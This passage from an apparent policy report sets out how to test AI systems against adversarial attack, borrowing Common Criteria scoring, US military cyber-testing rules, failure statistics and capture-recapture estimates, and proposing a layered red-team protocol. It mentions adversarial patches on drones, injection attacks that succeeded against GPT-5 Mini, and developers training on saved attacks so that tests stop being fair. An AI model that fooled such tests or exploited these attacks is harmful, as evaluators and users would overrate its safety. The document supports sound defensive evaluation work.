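| Knowledge of the product | 0 (public) to 11 (known to a few people) | 7 (known to certain teams) | 0 | 0 |
| Access to the product | 0 (unlimited) to 10 (difficult) | 1 (under a day) | 1 | 1 |
| Equipment | 0 (standard) to 9 (several custom-made kinds) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 18 | 11 | 4 |
| Attacker needed | | Moderate | Enhanced-basic | Basic |

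A total of 9 or less means that a basic attacker could succeed. A total of 10 to 13 requires an enhanced-basic attacker, 14 to 19 a moderate one, and 20 to 24 a high one. A product fails if an attacker at or below the level it is supposed to resist could succeed. If the drone in the example is claimed to resist moderate attackers, it fails in all three cases. If it is claimed to resist only basic attackers, it fails once the weights have leaked and someone has published the attack program.

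Under this method, an evaluator who finds a weakness should also write a script that describes, step by step, how to carry out the attack on another copy of the product. The script makes the attack repeatable, and the points make the verdict easier to compare with others. For AI systems, the points would also distinguish between models with the same robust accuracy. Two models might both fall to 10% accuracy, one when attacked by a student with a downloaded program and the other when attacked by a team of experts with stolen weights.

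Ratings still depend heavily on the evaluator's judgment. The Common Criteria manual says that its point values are "not mathematically proven", and evaluators may choose values between those in its tables. They often estimate what a full attack would require without carrying it out, although they must record their reasons. Weaknesses that are hard to exploit alone may be easier to exploit in combination. Most importantly, evaluators rate only the attacks they thought of.

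The totals also depend on the version of the method. GlobalPlatform (2026), in slides for a working group of attack experts, compares the general scale with the one for smartcards. The general scale gives up to 19 points for time. The smartcard scale rates finding an attack separately from using it, with up to 6 points for the time spent finding it and up to 10 for the time spent using it. AI testers would benefit from the same split, because an adversarial patch may take weeks to design but minutes to print. The patch may also work on every drone that runs the same model, and GlobalPlatform calls attacks that scale across connected devices "catastrophic".

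Security standards also allow fixed tests. A technical report by ISO/IEC (2022) on the latest revision of the Common Criteria describes two main approaches to evaluation, attack-based and specification-based. In the first, the evaluator looks for ways to break into the product, while in the second, the evaluator mostly runs tests that experts have written in advance for that type of product.

Time limits also have a precedent in cybersecurity evaluation. *Fixed-time cybersecurity evaluation methodology for ICT products* (iTeh Standards, 2022) summarizes EN 17640, a European standard that defines evaluators' skill levels and estimates the work for each task so that a laboratory can plan an evaluation of fixed length. This makes the effort repeatable, though what an evaluator finds in that time may still vary.

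### How the US military tests for cyberattacks

US military cyber testing combines a cooperative vulnerability and penetration assessment, in which testers work with the system's owners to find weaknesses, with an adversarial assessment, in which they act as the enemy. The Pentagon's operational test office (DOT&E, 2016) wrote that testers should use the cooperative phase to help decide what to examine in the adversarial phase, which must still "allow for the discovery of additional threat vectors".

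DOT&E also set an order for the attacks in the adversarial assessment. Testers start with attacks that are hard to detect and move on to more obvious ones, while observers record what the defenders notice. Another team can follow the same order with different attacks, and the results show how sophisticated an attack has to be to go unnoticed.

The Department of War (a name the Department of Defense now also uses) covers cyber tests during development in a newer manual, *Cyber Developmental Test and Evaluation* (2026). The manual comes close to letting testers adapt while keeping the test reproducible. The test plan must define how freely testers may move within the system, "adapting to emerging situations during testing". If they depart from the plan, they must record the change, the new conditions and their reasons. Another team can then follow what happened, even though nobody could have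 written it down in advance.

The manual also forbids testers to use their knowledge that a component will fail as a reason to leave it out or change the plan. AI test programs could copy this rule directly. Without it, a program under pressure could run AutoAttack on a defense that AutoAttack can't test properly and skip the attack that would break it.

The manual is a precedent for AI mainly in how it organizes tests. It requires qualified test teams that are independent of the system's development, and it has them test again after each fix. It lists poisoned training data and stolen models among the attack surfaces to consider, but it gives no procedure for attacking a model. The testers still decide which attacks to try and when they have tried enough.

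### What 300 failures show

Suppose a team makes 300 independent attempts with one attack, and all of them fail. If the attack's true success rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The highest rate still compatible with the result at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

$$(1-p)^{300} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 0.0099$$

The attack's success rate is therefore probably below 1%. When every attempt fails, dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives a rough upper limit on the success rate, so the limit is about 3% after 100 failures and about 0.1% after 3,000.

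The attempts have to be independent. Testers might put a patch on ten vehicles and photograph each one 30 times. If the patch works in either all or none of the photographs of each vehicle, the 300 photographs count as only ten attempts, and the limit rises to 26%. The ten vehicles must also resemble those that the system will encounter in use.

Even a perfect sample bounds the success rate of only the attack sampled. For example, the fixed injection never worked on GPT-5 Mini, but search attacks on the same model often succeeded. Eighty independent failures would put an upper bound of 3.7% on the fixed injection's success rate. More attempts with it would have lowered that bound but given no information about the search attacks.

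### Estimating what two teams missed

A program that hires two teams can roughly estimate how many weaknesses both missed. Biologists use the same method, capture-recapture, to count fish in a lake. They mark the fish in one catch, release them, and see how many marked fish turn up in the next.

Suppose team A finds 8 weaknesses and team B finds 6, with 4 in common. B found 4 of A's 8, or half. If B found half of all the weaknesses, and it found 6, there must be 12 in total:

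$$\hat N = \frac{n_A\, n_B}{m} = \frac{8 \times 6}{4} = 12$$

Together the teams found 8 + 6 − 4 = 10 different weaknesses, so about 2 remain. With numbers this small, the estimate depends heavily on the overlap, as the table shows for the same two teams.

| Found by both teams | Different weaknesses found | Estimated total | Estimated number still unfound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 | 24 | 12 |
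| 3 | 11 | 16 | 5 |
| 4 | 10 | 12 | 2 |
| 5 | 9 | 9.6 | 0.6 |
| 6 | 8 | 8 | 0 |

If B had happened to miss one of the four shared weaknesses and find a different one, the estimate of undiscovered weaknesses would have risen from 2 to 5. Someone also has to decide whether two reports describe the same weakness. For example, one team may report that the model misses trucks at dusk, and the other that it misses dark trucks.

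The method assumes that the teams search independently and that every weakness is about equally easy to find. Teams that think alike break both assumptions. Suppose the system has ten more weaknesses that neither team knows how to look for. The teams would still find 8 and 6 with 4 in common, and the estimate would still be 12, although the true number is 22. If the teams instead divide the work between them, they will find few weaknesses in common and the estimate will be too high.

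The two attacks on "Ensemble everything everywhere" illustrate the problem with using capture-recapture when teams work similarly. On average, one attack left 11.3 of 100 pictures correctly classified, the other left 13.8, and 10.9 survived both. The attacks therefore broke 88.7 and 86.2 pictures, with 85.8 in common. From these figures, capture-recapture estimates that 89.1 pictures can be broken, which is the number the two attacks had already broken between them. But both teams attacked a copy of the network without CrossMax and averaged gradients over random draws, so their agreement shows only that this approach would break few, if any, more pictures. A different approach might still break some of the remaining 11.

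The estimate is most useful as a warning. If two good teams find almost entirely different weaknesses, many more probably remain, and the program should keep testing. A large overlap is reassuring only if the teams had different backgrounds and no contact with each other.

### A layered protocol

A program could combine these methods as follows:

1. **Fix the claim and the scoring.** Before any attack, the program writes down the threat model, the required accuracy and a separate script that checks saved inputs. It tests the script on a picture that breaks the limit, to make sure the script rejects it.
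2. **Run a standard suite as a gate.** Testers try the suite on a network with a known result and then on the system. A system that fails goes back to its developer. A system that passes moves on to the next step but isn't yet accepted.
3. **Run diagnostic checks.** Planted adversarial examples and the indicators of attack failure show whether the suite's result deserves any trust, and where a tailored attack might begin.
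4. **Give experts a fixed amount of time.** The program sets the number of people, their skills, the days, the computation and the access, normally including the weights. The experts choose the attack and log what they try. For important decisions, two teams work separately.
5. **Save everything.** This includes the altered inputs, the attack programs, the software versions and the log. The scoring script, run by someone outside the attack team, determines the result.
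6. **Repeat the saved attacks after every update.** Software developers call this regression testing. It checks that an update hasn't brought back an old fault.

Step 6 requires the attack programs as well as the inputs. Old inputs can fail against a retrained model even if the weakness remains. For example, pictures computed on one trained copy of the 2017 network of Mądry and colleagues do less damage to another copy than a direct attack does. Testers who only replayed saved pictures after retraining could mistake this difference for an improvement.

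The time limit in step 4 affects the measured accuracy more than it affects clear verdicts. On "Ensemble everything everywhere", a team that ran out of time just before the final round of tuning would have overstated the defense's accuracy by 16 points but still shown that AutoAttack's figure was badly wrong. The log should record accuracy after each stage. If accuracy was still falling when time ran out, the final figure is too high, and the program can extend the test.

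### Cost, secrecy, retraining and unequal teams

Tailored attacks can be expensive, and the Department of War manual tells planners to budget for test teams that are in low supply and high demand. Running the standard suite first reduces the experts' work. In the earlier invented example, it left them only 28 of 100 defenses to attack. AI agents could reduce that work further by attacking those 28 first. Programs can also save expert time by ordering a new tailored attack only after a significant change. The manual's list of reasons to reassess a system is a good start and includes new software releases, changes to the architecture and newly discovered kinds of attack. For a low-stakes system, a program might reasonably stop after step 3, as long as it doesn't describe the result as proof of robustness.

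Secrecy is harder to deal with, because developers may refuse to hand over their weights and the saved attacks are themselves dangerous. A patch that fools a drone in a test may also fool it in a war. A program can classify the files and publish only the verdict and the effort spent reaching it, but secrecy also hides mistakes. Fort could find the bug in the attack on his defense because the attack's code was open to him. A program that keeps its attacks secret needs another way to catch mistakes, such as letting the developer's engineers inspect the attack at the test site without taking a copy, or having another government team check the results.

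Developers may train their models on the saved attacks, and inspection makes this more likely. When researchers retrained the WARD-2B detector on malicious pop-ups, for example, it stopped them all but also flagged most harmless pop-ups. A retest should therefore measure ordinary performance again, and the program should keep some attacks hidden from the developer. Developers can still learn a little about the hidden attacks from each pass or fail, so the program has to replace them from time to time.

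Training a defense on attacks is legitimate in itself, since adversarial training does the same. But the saved attacks are no longer a fair test of a defense that was trained on them, and a new tailored attack may still work even if all the saved ones fail.

The remaining objection is that teams differ in skill, so a bidder may lose a contract because it faced better attackers. The US military already certifies its cyber red teams. Under the Department of Defense's *DoD Cyber Red Teams* (2024), the National Security Agency uses set metrics to score how well each team can imitate an adversary, and US Cyber Command accredits the teams. For AI, an examiner could give each team a few defenses with known weaknesses and count how many it breaks within the time limit.

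Certification sets a minimum standard, which may be too low. Executive Gov reported that the Pentagon's test office found, in more than 50 cyber assessments from fiscal 2018, that its red teams were still less capable than advanced adversaries. Equally capable red teams would make a competition fair, but if they are all weaker than the enemy, every bidder will look safer than it is.

In a competition, the same teams can attack every bidder's system for the same number of days. The teams will learn as they go, so the program should vary the order in which each team attacks the systems. The report for each system should state who attacked it, for how long and with what access. Another program can then check a result such as "Two certified experts with the weights found no successful attack in ten days" by hiring two more certified experts.
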